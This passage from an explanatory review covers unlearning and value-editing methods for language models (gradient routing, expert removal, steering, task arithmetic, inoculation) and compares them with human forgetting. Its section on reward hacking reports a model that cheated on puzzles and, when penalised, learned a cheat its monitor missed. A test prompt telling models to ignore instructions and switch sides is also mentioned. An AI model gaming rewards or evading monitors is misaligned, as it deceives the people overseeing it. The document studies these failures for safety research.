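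A developer could keep the uncut model for trusted users, such as medical researchers. At the standard settings, however, that model had learned biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. With looser masks, the figure was 70% before the cut and 12% after it, so improving the model for trusted users made the removal slightly weaker.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text rather than whether they could answer questions. The developer must also choose the subject before training, so SGTM can't help an essayist who asks to have forty essays removed from an existing model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects, each with its own removable module, and reports that one such model approximates five separately trained models with different data filtered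 out, though these subjects also need labels before training.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to give existing models a removable part. Their method, REX, works on models that have experts and a router, like FlexOlmo. It has three main steps:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router chooses much more often for the unwanted subject than for ordinary text. Copy them as new experts and weaken the originals.
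2. Train the model further. Text on the unwanted subject may change only the new experts, and ordinary text only the old ones. Extra loss terms teach the router to send the unwanted subject to the new experts.
3. Delete the new experts, then apply a light round of RMU to what remains.

The researchers tested REX on three large open models, using the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. The biology results for one model, Intern-S2, show how much each step contributed. Guessing would give a score of 25%.

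| Stage | Accuracy on WMDP biology |
|---|---|
| Original model | 83.4% |
| After further training, new experts in place | 79.4% |
| Same number of old experts deleted at random instead | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 64.3% |
| After the light round of RMU | 29.6% |
| After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning | 55.0% |

The random cut served as a control, showing that deleting experts does not by itself remove the subject. But deleting the right ones lowered accuracy by only 15 percentage points, and RMU lowered it by another 35. Much of that second drop disappeared after fine-tuning. Even so, the removal lasted better with REX than with RMU alone, where the same fine-tuning raised accuracy from 37.4% to 82.0%. On Qwen3.5, accuracy rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU.

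The comparison favours REX because Jin and colleagues put the new experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so the experts could absorb whatever the model relearned. Someone who downloads and retrains the public version would not have these experts. The fine-tuning data also left out life sciences, which makes this a milder test than SGTM's. Removal also lowered Qwen3.5's score on the general test MMLU from 82.4% to 77.2% before fine-tuning, with most of the loss in biology and health.

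### From knowledge to behaviour

The SGTM experiments did not test values. Ward and colleagues came closer to doing so when they used gradient routing against *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a task by cheating. They added two sets of neurons to an 8-billion-weight Qwen model and trained it with reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles that it could solve honestly or by cheating in three ways. A monitor recognised only one of the three ways of cheating. Attempts that the monitor flagged changed only one of the added sets of neurons, and the researchers deleted that set after training.

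Before pruning, the model cheated in the recognisable way on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, cheating of every kind was close to zero. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts instead, the model learned to cheat in a way the monitor missed, and did so about 26% of the time. Routing avoids this because the monitor's output never affects the reward, so training does not favour cheats that the monitor misses.

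In a second experiment, a 32-billion-weight model was trained on examples of programming work, half of which contained cheating, and then pruned. When a prompt told the pruned model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did. A model trained only on the honest examples cheated on about 30%, so pruning did more than remove what the model had learned from the cheating examples. The result comes from a single training run, and a developer might not want a model that ignores such an instruction.

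A model's leaning on car bans would be harder to route than cheating, because the developer would have to label the text that teaches it, and some of that text may discuss air pollution or road deaths without mentioning a ban. Absorption might carry unlabelled arguments for a ban into the reserved part, but it might also carry in ordinary facts about traffic, and pruning that part would then remove both.

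## Changing a value after a model has learned it

When developers remove a fact from a model, such as where someone was born, they succeed if the model no longer knows it. A value can't be removed in the same way. When a user asks whether cities should ban cars, the model can support a ban, oppose it, stay neutral or decline to answer, and each of these is a position. Developers who train out one stance therefore have to choose another to replace it.

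A value also has no natural forget set, since many of the texts that teach it may never state it. Most methods for changing a value therefore add new training examples, an adjustment to the weights or activations, or an instruction, instead of deleting something.

### Mixing the opinions of two groups

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured how the balance of opinions in a model's later training affects the model's leaning, and whether more training can undo that effect. They took questions from Pew Research Center surveys in the US and compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only questions where the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions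 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

The researchers used half the questions for training, each reworded 25 ways, and the other half to test whether a leaning carried over to new questions. For each comparison, they built eleven training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

They trained base versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo, with 7 or 8 billion weights, along five paths. Every path began with SFT. One used only SFT, and the others added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning. Here, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and training favoured those that scored above their average.

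The *agreement score* measures which group a model sides with:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives group one's most common answer, and n₂ is the same for group two. A score of 0.5 means the model agrees equally with both groups. The *amplification score* measures how far the model goes beyond its training mix. It is the agreement score minus group one's share of the training answers if that share is more than half, and the share minus the agreement score if it is less than half.

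Suppose 70% of the training answers come from group one. On 100 test questions, the model gives group one's answer 90 times, group two's 8 times, and some other answer twice. Its agreement score is 90/98, or 0.918, and its amplification score is 0.918 − 0.70 = 0.218.

The table gives the average amplification for each path in percentage points, across the three models and three comparisons.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
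|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17 | −7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +13 | −9 |

On the covered questions, training exaggerated the imbalance in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and path. On new questions, the models still leaned towards the group that dominated their training data, but usually by less than the imbalance in that data.

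Part of the amplification comes from counting only the model's most probable answer. A model that gave group one's answer a probability of 0.7 on every question would have learned the 70:30 mix perfectly, but it would score 1.0 because group one's answer would always be the most probable. When Liu and colleagues compared whole probability distributions instead, amplification shrank on every path, especially SFT, but did not disappear.

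Amplification also mostly disappeared when the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering. They still learned a leaning, but their agreement stayed close to the training mix. In the ready-made chat versions of the same models, however, answers given after reasoning were further from balance (0.21 on average) than direct answers (0.14).

A more serious doubt is that the models may have partly learned which option number to pick, since reversing the order of the answer options usually reversed their leaning too. Rewording the instructions made much less difference, but the results may still not carry over to the opinions models express in open conversation.

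### Training a model back to balance

To test whether a learned value could be removed, Liu and colleagues started with eleven Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They tried every possible mix in a final stage of training for each model, looking for one that would bring its agreement to 0.5. They then did the same with Qwen and OLMo, for a total of 33 starting models.

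A second round of SFT restored balance in all 33, with a final mix between 40% and 60%. A roughly balanced set of examples was enough, however one-sided the model had been.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) preserved more of the old leaning. When the final training set was balanced, the models stayed close to their starting leanings. The Llama model that had learned only Republican answers kept that leaning until 70% of the preferred answers were Democratic.

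With GRPO, that model still leaned Republican even when every reward went to Democratic answers, probably because GRPO learns only from differences among the eight answers it samples. If a model gives the Democratic answer once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of its groups of eight will contain one, and the model learns nothing from a group of identical answers.

Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were the hardest to reverse. When GRPO came last, 17 of the 33 starting models never reached balance with any mix, and when DPO came last, ten never did. So the path that amplified least, SFT followed by DPO and GRPO, also made an existing leaning hardest to reverse. SFT corrects a value more predictably, provided the developer balances the examples carefully, because SFT exaggerates any imbalance in them.

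### Equal scores, different histories

Two models with the same score can differ in how easily someone can change their answers. Liu and colleagues pushed 297 versions of the Llama model towards the opposing party's answers and measured the *flip rate*, the share of answers on the model's own side that changed to the other side's most common answer. The table covers models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training.

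| Leaning after the first stage | Prompt to ignore instructions and switch sides | Last weight update halved | Fine-tuning on 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

The models that had once leaned Republican changed their answers least in response to the prompt but most when their weights changed. The test's design partly explains the 59%, because halving the update that made a Republican model Democratic brings back some of its old answers. The fine-tuning result is stronger evidence. Among models trained in three stages, fine-tuning on 40 examples flipped 83% of answers in those that had gone from Republican to Democratic, compared with 28% in those that had leaned Democratic at both points. A reversed value can therefore behave like suppressed knowledge, which also returns after a little retraining.

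The leanings also passed to student models, as in subliminal learning. Pairs of teachers with opposite leanings answered maths, general-knowledge and common-sense questions, 5,000 of each, none of which involved opinions. On average, students trained on the answers leaned slightly towards their own teacher's side. The two teachers' agreement scores differed by about 63 points on the covered questions, while their students' scores differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points.

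### The pull of earlier training

A changed value may drift back when someone trains the model further. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this *elasticity*. In the paper's theory, a little new training worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as the training that changed the value, the model's fit to the value-changing data would worsen about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. The proof assumes that the model learns all the datasets together and that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, so it is only a rough guide to training in stages.

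In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama 2 and Gemma models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models given more examples in the first round scored higher than the others before the second round but lower after it. Their scores fell quickly and then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as a return towards the pretrained state. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

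In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) argue that a pull towards pretraining can't explain everything. They gave models different amounts of safety training, then reversed it until all the models scored about the same as they had before it. When they repeated the safety training, the models that had originally had more of it relearned faster. With only a pull towards pretraining, models with equal scores should have relearned at about the same speed. The same thing happened with misaligned behaviour, so a model trained back to good behaviour can become misaligned again after only a few training steps.

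They also found that narrow training wears off faster. In a simplified version of their theory, the force that pushes a model back is

rebound = −p · Σ a(i)² + (1 − p) · Σ b(i)²

Here p is the probability that the model gives a desired answer, a(i) is the probability that the next token of a desired answer is i, and b(i) is the same for undesired answers. Suppose p is 0.9 and undesired answers are equally likely to start with any of ten tokens, so Σ b(i)² is 0.1. If every desired answer starts with the same token, Σ a(i)² is 1 and the rebound is −0.89. If desired answers are also equally likely to start with any of ten tokens, the rebound is only −0.08.

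The experiments fitted this prediction, although Huang and colleagues did not measure the forces themselves. Models that had learned safety from a fixed template lost it faster than models that had learned from varied answers, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety. A developer who teaches a model to be neutral about car bans should therefore use many different neutral answers rather than one stock sentence. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that the later training examples most likely to trigger a return to old behaviour are those that differ most from what the changed model would write.

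### Subtracting a weight update

Another way to change a value is to teach a copy of the model *more* of it, then subtract what the copy learned. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls the difference in weights a *task vector*:

τ = θ(tuned copy) − θ(original)

θ(edited) = θ(original) − λ · τ

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on answers that support a car ban, and one weight rises from 0.50 to 0.54. For that weight, τ is 0.04, so with λ = 0.5 the edited weight is 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.48. The subtraction needs no further training, so the developer can quickly try different values of λ. In the paper, this method made language models write less toxic text and made image models forget particular tasks, with little effect on the control tasks.

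*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) measured the side effects in image models, using updates taken from one model to edit another. At an edit strength (λ) of 0.5, accuracy fell by 23.0 points on the unwanted task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tasks. At λ = 1, the losses were 35.2, 4.5 and 6.7 points. Doubling the strength lowered accuracy on the unwanted task by only 12 more points but roughly quadrupled the losses on the control tasks. Beyond λ = 1, all three scores fell together.

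*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that adding several such updates works only if they change the weights in nearly independent directions. Subtraction probably has a similar weakness, because an update learned from arguments for a car ban may also contain facts about traffic and a general habit of taking sides. The formula also doesn't specify which λ would make the model neutral, so a large λ could turn support into opposition.

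### Steering the model's activations

*Activation steering* leaves the weights alone and adds a steering vector to the model's activations while it writes. Here the vector, v, is the average difference at one layer between answers that support a ban and answers that oppose it. At each token, the program changes the activations h to

h(new) = h + α · v

A negative α weakens support for the ban, and the effect grows as α moves further from zero in either direction. Steering only suppresses the value, because the developer or anyone who has downloaded the model can switch it off at any time.

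In Liu and colleagues' tests, steering flipped 14% of the Llama models' answers and 29% of the Qwen models', while a prompt telling the models to switch sides flipped 15% and 23%. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering with prompting more broadly by also measuring damage to language quality, ability, safety and reliability. In both models it examined, any steering method that changed the target behaviour more than a plain prompt also caused more side effects. Stronger steering generally increased both the change in behaviour and the side effects.

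The side effects are also hard to predict from the vectors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered three models on 67 behaviours and recorded how each intervention affected the other behaviours. The similarity between two behaviours' vectors explained at most 23% of the effect that steering one had on the other. A developer can't assume that a vector for car bans won't change a model's politeness just because the two vectors point in different directions. The paper offers a more successful forecasting method, which ranks the likely side effects before anyone applies the steering.

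### Keeping a trait from being learned

If a developer knows that the next round of training data contains a value, preventing the model from learning it can be easier than removing it later. A *persona vector* is a steering vector for a character trait, such as flattering the user. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a program can compute one from a written description alone. Subtracting the vector from a finished model weakens the trait. In *preventative steering*, the developer instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards.

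Adding an unwanted trait during training can keep a model from learning it, as a toy example shows. Suppose a model's level of flattery is w + v, where training can change w and the developer sets v. w starts at 0, and a level of 3 best fits the training data. If v is 0, training raises w to 3. If the developer instead sets v to 3, the model already fits the data, so w stays at 0. When the developer removes v after training, the level of flattery falls to 0.

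This logic holds only partly in real models. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught flattery or made-up facts. This raised the models' scores for these traits to 89–100%. With the strongest preventative steering, the scores were still 28–76% for flattery and 70–95% for made-up facts.

General knowledge barely changed, with MMLU scores varying by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs, but safety changed a good deal. Steering against made-up facts cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72% to 4% in one model, even though the model still often made up facts. Steering against flattery had smaller effects that differed between safety tests. In the largest model, one test showed no change, another improved, and in a third, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. Each result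 comes from a single run. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found a welcome side effect: preventative steering raised accuracy on a question-answering task from 41% to 49%, for reasons its authors could not fully explain.

*Inoculation prompting* serves the same purpose using a written instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out afterwards, the models answered in English but often still used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the models answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

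They propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the weights only a little. For example, if the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.05 to 0.95, the gap that drives the training step shrinks from 0.95 to 0.05. An instruction about an unrelated subject doesn't help. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that many prompts fail to bring out the trait they describe, so developers should test a prompt before relying on it.

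An inoculated model may still show the unwanted trait when given certain prompts. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could still make it give harmful answers on other subjects. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) adds that an unwanted trait can reappear under unrelated prompts, and that inoculation can also weaken the behaviour the developer wants. The paper's remedy needs a few clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. The researchers paired these examples with varied ordinary prompts, repeated them so that 5% of the data made up 25% of training, and inoculated everything else. The unwanted trait then appeared less often in all six experiments, but the models could still show it on request.

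### Choosing a method and checking the result

The right method depends mainly on where the value is and who will have access to the weights.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The next training set contains the value | Replace the examples, or inoculate them if they are needed | The value remains behind some prompts |
| The developer runs the model on its own servers | A written instruction, then steering if that fails | A user's prompt may override it |
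| The weights will be public, or the change has to last | SFT on varied examples in the intended balance | Imbalance in the examples grows, and old answers may return |
| The developer wants a quick trial | Subtracting a weight update with a small λ | Damage to related knowledge |

Whichever method the developer chooses, the check can follow the same steps:

1. Before changing anything, write down the intended shares of support, neutrality and opposition, and the abilities that must stay the same.
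2. Measure the model's current answers, with reworded questions, reversed options, open conversation and tasks in which the model has to act on the value.
3. Apply the method at several strengths, and choose the one that comes closest to the intended shares.
4. Repeat the measurements on questions left out of training, and add tests of general ability and more than one test of safety.
5. Give one copy the relearning test for values, and fine-tune another on unrelated data to see whether the old answers drift back.

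### Who decides what counts as balanced

Liu and colleagues call a model balanced if it agrees equally often with two groups, so the result depends on which groups they compare. In their religion comparison, a balanced model agrees with evangelical Protestants as often as with everyone else combined, although evangelicals are a minority of Americans. A model that matched the population would score differently. Using each group's most common answer also exaggerates the differences between groups, since Democrats and Republicans had similar spreads of opinion on many questions.

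A score of 0.5 can describe two kinds of model. After SFT on a balanced mix, the models spread their probability over several answers. After SFT, DPO and GRPO, they gave high-confidence answers that sided with Democrats on about half the questions and with Republicans on the rest, so a user who asked about only one issue would get a one-sided answer.

In practice, the company that trains the model settles these questions when it picks the groups, the issues and the target. Erasure and copyright law leave that choice to the company. It could let a representative sample of the public decide, as Coyne suggests for political controversies, but someone would still have to choose which country's public to ask and which questions call for balance. Few people would want a model to be evenly split on whether to help with a crime, for example. Outsiders can judge these choices only if the company publishes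 its target and the questions it used to test the model.

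## How forgetting in models compares with forgetting in people

A political leaning that returns after a model is fine-tuned on 40 examples resembles a half-forgotten poem that comes back after one reading. In both cases, something survived that ordinary questions did not reveal. Psychologists have studied this since the nineteenth century, and their methods carry over to models quite well, although their explanations often don't apply.

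### Savings on relearning

In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and learned them again. He measured his memory by how much time the first learning saved him later. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, write this as

savings = (L − L(t)) / L

Here L is the time it first took to learn a list, and L(t) is the time it takes to relearn it after a delay t. A list that took 20 minutes to learn and 15 to relearn has a saving of 25%, even if the person could not recite any syllables before relearning it. Ebbinghaus's saving after 24 hours was 33.7%. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) reports similar results from one person who spent 70 hours learning lists and relearning them after 20 minutes to 31 days.

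The relearning test for models uses the same idea, with a clean model's learning time in place of L. In the biology experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering*, the model that had unlearned the subject through RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model, and the strictly filtered model needed 92 million. The saving is

(92 − 13) / 92 = 0.86

or 86%. The model whose reserved neurons the researchers had cut also needed 92 million tokens, so its saving was zero.

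Murre and Chessa explain that the sizes of two savings can be compared only if learning proceeds at a steady rate. Ebbinghaus's learning apparently did. A set of six lists took him 1,270 seconds to learn. If he had already spent L₁ seconds on the lists the day before, steady learning predicts that he would need 1,270 − 0.337 × L₁ seconds to finish. Reading the lists 32 times took about 1,286 seconds, so the predicted time was 837 seconds, and he actually needed 863. Language models usually learn quickly at first and then slow down, so the first million tokens bring more progress than the tenth million. The savings therefore don't show that the unlearned model kept 86% of its biology knowledge, or that it remembered more than Ebbinghaus did.

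Savings also have to be measured against a clean model rather than one that starts from random weights. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a 7-billion-weight model whose developers filtered out text about the programming language Rust and later put it back. The model made up half of its deficit on Rust after 9.4 million tokens of ordinary training data. An unfiltered model that started from random weights had needed 450 million tokens to reach the same accuracy. The formula would give the filtered model a saving of 98%, although it had read very little Rust. Even when the researchers counted only Rust tokens, including the 259,000 that the filter had missed, the filtered model needed 28% as many as the unfiltered one. Its knowledge of other things helped it learn Rust, much as knowing Spanish helps someone learn Italian.

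### Pushing a memory away

People can also deliberately make a memory harder to recall. Psychologists call this suppression too, though they mean the effort and not the resulting state. Anderson and Green (2001), in *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control*, taught students 40 pairs of unrelated words, such as "ordeal" and "roach". The first word of a pair then appeared on a screen for up to four seconds. For some pairs, the students had to say the second word. For others, they had to look at the first word while keeping the second out of their minds.

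Later the researchers asked for all the words. After 16 attempts to suppress a word, students recalled it less often than words whose partners had never appeared on the screen. Offering money for correct answers made little difference. In a further experiment, students who thought of the word but didn't say it aloud showed no such forgetting, so holding back an answer was not enough to weaken the memory.

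The effort might have weakened the link between "ordeal" and "roach", or it might have made "roach" itself harder to recall. To distinguish the two, Anderson and Green gave the students a new cue, "insect r__". Recall was again lower, which suggests that the effort had affected the memory itself. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) reports that researchers have replicated the forgetting many times, but that it is less robust with new cues. The review also casts doubt on the popular belief that trying to suppress a thought makes it return more often, because that effect was no longer significant once a meta-analysis corrected for small-study bias.

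Rephrasing a question is the same kind of test for an unlearned model. Many models fail on the original wording but answer the new one, so they seem to have lost the link to the memory rather than the memory itself. The effect can also be much larger in models than in people. In *What Do We Really Know about Cognitive Inhibition*, people recalled 75% of the words they had tried to suppress and 83% of the comparison words. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning cut a 6-billion-weight model's score on the unwanted material from 78.9 to zero, and retraining brought it back to 78.2.

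### Lost memories in mice

Researchers can sometimes recover a memory without teaching it again. In a 2015 experiment, mice received a foot shock in a particular chamber. Some then got a drug that blocks protein production, which brains need to stabilise new memories. When the mice returned to the chamber the next day, the drugged ones froze in fear much less than the untreated ones.

In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the researchers had tagged the cells that were active during the shock so that blue light would switch them on. When they shone the light in a different, harmless chamber, the drugged mice froze as much as the untreated ones. A day later, back in the original chamber without the light, the drugged mice again showed little fear. They still had the memory, even though the chamber no longer triggered it.

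The tagged cells of the drugged mice lacked the strengthened synapses that normally follow learning. These cells were still connected to other tagged cells more often than to untagged ones, so the researchers proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory and that strong synapses help retrieve it.

Light can produce the same result as drugs. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports that mice shocked at 17 days old, which had naturally forgotten the shock by adulthood, froze when light activated the cells tagged in infancy. Mice that had been in the same chamber without a shock did not freeze. However, *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* cautions that activating cells with light also changes the activity of nearby neurons, so the tagged cells may not account for the whole recovery.

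A relearning test on a model gives weaker evidence of this kind, because retraining supplies new information along with whatever it revives. The closest counterpart to the light would be a change inside the model that restores an old fact without supplying any example of it.

### Old facts hidden by new ones

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen described how a neural network that learns one set of material and then another can lose most of the first. They called this *catastrophic interference*, now usually called catastrophic forgetting. Zheng, Cai and colleagues argued in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) that some of the loss is only apparent. In their experiments, the first steps of new training disrupted the model's ability to apply its knowledge to the old task, but the knowledge itself largely remained.

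In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) worked out how this can happen. They trained a small language model on the biographies of two groups of invented people. Group A's details, such as home towns and employers, came from one half of a list of possible answers, and group B's came from the other half. They then trained the model only on new people whose details came from group B's half. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered although none of those facts reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

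The collapse happens because training changes the scores for all the old facts in the same way. Questions about home towns have the same form, so learning that several new people come from B's towns also makes those towns more likely answers for everyone else. Suppose the model gives Leeds, someone's correct home town, a score of 5, and Bath, one of B's towns, a score of 2. If training adds 4 to all of B's towns, Bath scores 6 and becomes the model's answer. Subtracting the shared 4 makes Leeds the answer again. But if training also adds 4 to Bath for this person alone, perhaps because a new person has a similar name, Bath still scores 6 after the subtraction and the model still answers incorrectly.

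Recovery depends on normalisation, a step in which the network rescales its activations to a fixed overall size, so a large shared push shrinks the part that distinguishes one person from another. This helps early on, when the model has learned nothing about the new people and its specific guesses are wrong. Once it has learned their towns, the push interferes with correct answers, and training reverses it for old and new people alike. The changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating, which explains the slow decline.

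Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2, a published model with 1 billion weights, on new facts and tracked its recall of facts it had already learned. When the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities, recall of the old facts worsened and then partly recovered. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered, probably because the shared push kept helping with the new facts, as a car model's name hints at its maker. In both cases, the researchers could restore most of the lost facts by removing the strongest direction of change from each weight update. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

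This is close to what the light did in mice, since the edit contained no old facts. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, and the researchers tested only one published model. Still, if a model stops stating an old fact after training on new material, its developer can't assume the fact is gone, because more of the same training may bring it back.

### What brains prune

A growing brain removes many of the connections it has formed. *Roles for Sleep in Neural and Behavioral Plasticity* says this refines the brain's wiring, and reports that defects in the process may contribute to developmental disorders. Much of the removal seems to happen during sleep. Neurons receive many of their signals on small outgrowths called spines. According to *Dendritic Spine Plasticity*, adolescent mice have a net loss of spines while asleep and a net gain while awake, so the total stays stable over a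 day. Sleep also removes some of the spines a mouse has just formed while learning a movement.

Whether a connection between neurons shrinks during sleep may depend partly on its strength, with strong connections less likely to shrink than weak ones. *Plasticity during Sleep Is Linked to Specific Regulation of Cortical Circuit Activity* cites a study in which the contact area between neurons shrank by an average of 18% during sleep, while the largest contacts were spared. The shrinking may lead to forgetting, or it may only offset the growth of other connections.

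Developers follow a similar rule when they prune a model to make it smaller, but selective pruning for unlearning does almost the opposite, removing neurons that matter a great deal to one subject. A brain also keeps learning while it prunes, so its remaining connections can adjust, whereas selective pruning cuts neurons out of a model that has already been trained.

### Unlearning in 1983

The idea of reversing a learning rule is much older than language models. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, studied a network whose neurons are each either on (+1) or off (−1). A memory is a pattern of these values. To store a pattern μ, the network changes the strength T of the connection between every pair of neurons i and j:

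ΔT(i, j) = μ(i) · μ(j)

When the network stores a pattern, it strengthens the connection between two neurons that have the same value in the pattern and weakens the connection between two that have opposite values. Given part of a stored pattern, the network then tends to settle into the whole pattern. It also settles into patterns that nobody stored. For example, after learning "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey", it may produce "Walter, grey".

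The researchers started the network from random values, let it settle into some pattern f, and weakly unlearned that pattern:

ΔT(i, j) = −ε · f(i) · f(j)

They set ε to 0.01, so each step undid a hundredth of one learning step. The effect is easiest to follow through a quantity they call energy, which falls as the network settles, like a ball rolling into a valley:

E(μ) = −Σ T(i, j) · μ(i) · μ(j), over all i ≠ j

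In a network of 32 neurons, unlearning a pattern once raises its energy by 0.01 × 32 × 31 = 9.92, which makes its valley shallower. The energy of an unrelated pattern, which matches it in exactly half of the neurons, falls by 0.32. Patterns that the network reaches too easily therefore become less accessible relative to the others. With five stored memories, unlearning reduced the ratio between the accessibility of the easiest and hardest to reach from about 3 to 1.4. The false memories also became less accessible.

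Gradient ascent reverses the sign of a learning step in the same way, and both methods do damage if they continue too long. Hopfield and colleagues warn that too much unlearning eventually destroys the stored memories. But they wanted to improve the memory and did not choose what it should forget. Later researchers used unlearning to store more patterns. *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning* (Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) reports that the ordinary network fails beyond about 0.14 patterns per neuron, or 140 patterns for 1,000 neurons. Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018), in *Dreaming neural networks*, raised the limit to one pattern per neuron by adding a "sleep" phase that removes false patterns and strengthens real ones.

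### Dreaming in order to forget

The word "sleep" refers to a proposal in the same issue of *Nature* as the 1983 network. Crick and Mitchison (1983) wrote in *The function of dream sleep* that "we dream in order to forget." They suggested that the brain uses reverse learning during REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. On their account, random signals from the brain stem set off unwanted patterns of activity in the cortex, and the brain then weakens the connections that produce them.

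Neither half of this theory has fared as well as its proponents hoped. *Dreams, endocannabinoids and itinerant dynamics in neural networks* explains that false memories were no longer central to the theory once researchers found learning rules that avoid overloading a network. On the biological side, *Neurophysiological Basis of Sleep's Function on Memory and Cognition*, a 2013 review, says the proposal was largely theoretical until a series of behavioural studies shortly before the review's publication.

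Later work on mice supports a link between REM sleep and forgetting. *REM refines and rescues memory representations* describes an experiment by Izawa and colleagues on neurons that produce melanin-concentrating hormone (MCH), some of which are active in REM sleep. When the researchers made these neurons more active during REM sleep, mice forgot more of what they had learned about a place or an object. Silencing the neurons during REM sleep made the mice forget less, but silencing them during waking or other sleep made no difference. *Tracing melanin-concentrating hormone function* adds that the neurons act by inhibiting cells in the hippocampus. The experiment supports the broad idea that REM sleep promotes forgetting more than it supports the proposed mechanism, because the mice lost real memories and inhibiting cells is not the same as running a learning rule backwards.

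### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

People can keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates. They gave each participant an unfamiliar task and then told them, falsely, that they had done well or badly. Afterwards, the researchers explained that they had chosen the result at random before the task. Many participants still rated their own ability in line with the false result, and observers who had watched everything, including the explanation, rated the participants the same way.

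A fuller debriefing that also explained how such impressions persist generally removed the participants' false views of themselves. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, then studied the role of explanation. They gave people fictional case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones, and asked some of them to explain why in writing. Someone who has thought of a good reason why risk-takers make better firefighters still has that reason after learning that the case studies were fictional.

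A model can also keep a value after its source is removed, but the explanation depends on what the developer did. Suppose the forty essays on car bans turn out to be forgeries. If the developer only deletes the files, the model still supports a ban. This is similar to the students' case, except that the students knew the evidence was false and the model hasn't been given that information. If the developer retrains the model from scratch without them and it still supports a ban, the comparison no longer holds, because the new weights start out random and can't preserve an earlier belief.

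The fuller debriefing has no exact counterpart in models either. A developer can tell the model in a prompt that the essays were forged, and the model may take this into account in its answer, but the next conversation starts without the correction.

### Copies, clean models and fixed weights

Nobody can compare a person with an otherwise identical person who never had the experience, so psychologists compare groups, or compare words that the same student did and didn't suppress. A developer with enough computing power can train a comparison model without the data to be forgotten, and can use the same data order and random seed to reduce chance differences.

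Testing a person's memory changes it. When Ebbinghaus relearned a list to measure how much he remembered, he strengthened his memory of it, so he needed new lists to test other delays. With a model, an assessor can run each relearning test on a separate copy and leave the original unchanged. But copies also make forgetting easier to reverse, because a single checkpoint saved beforehand can restore everything the model forgot, whereas a person has no earlier version to go back to.

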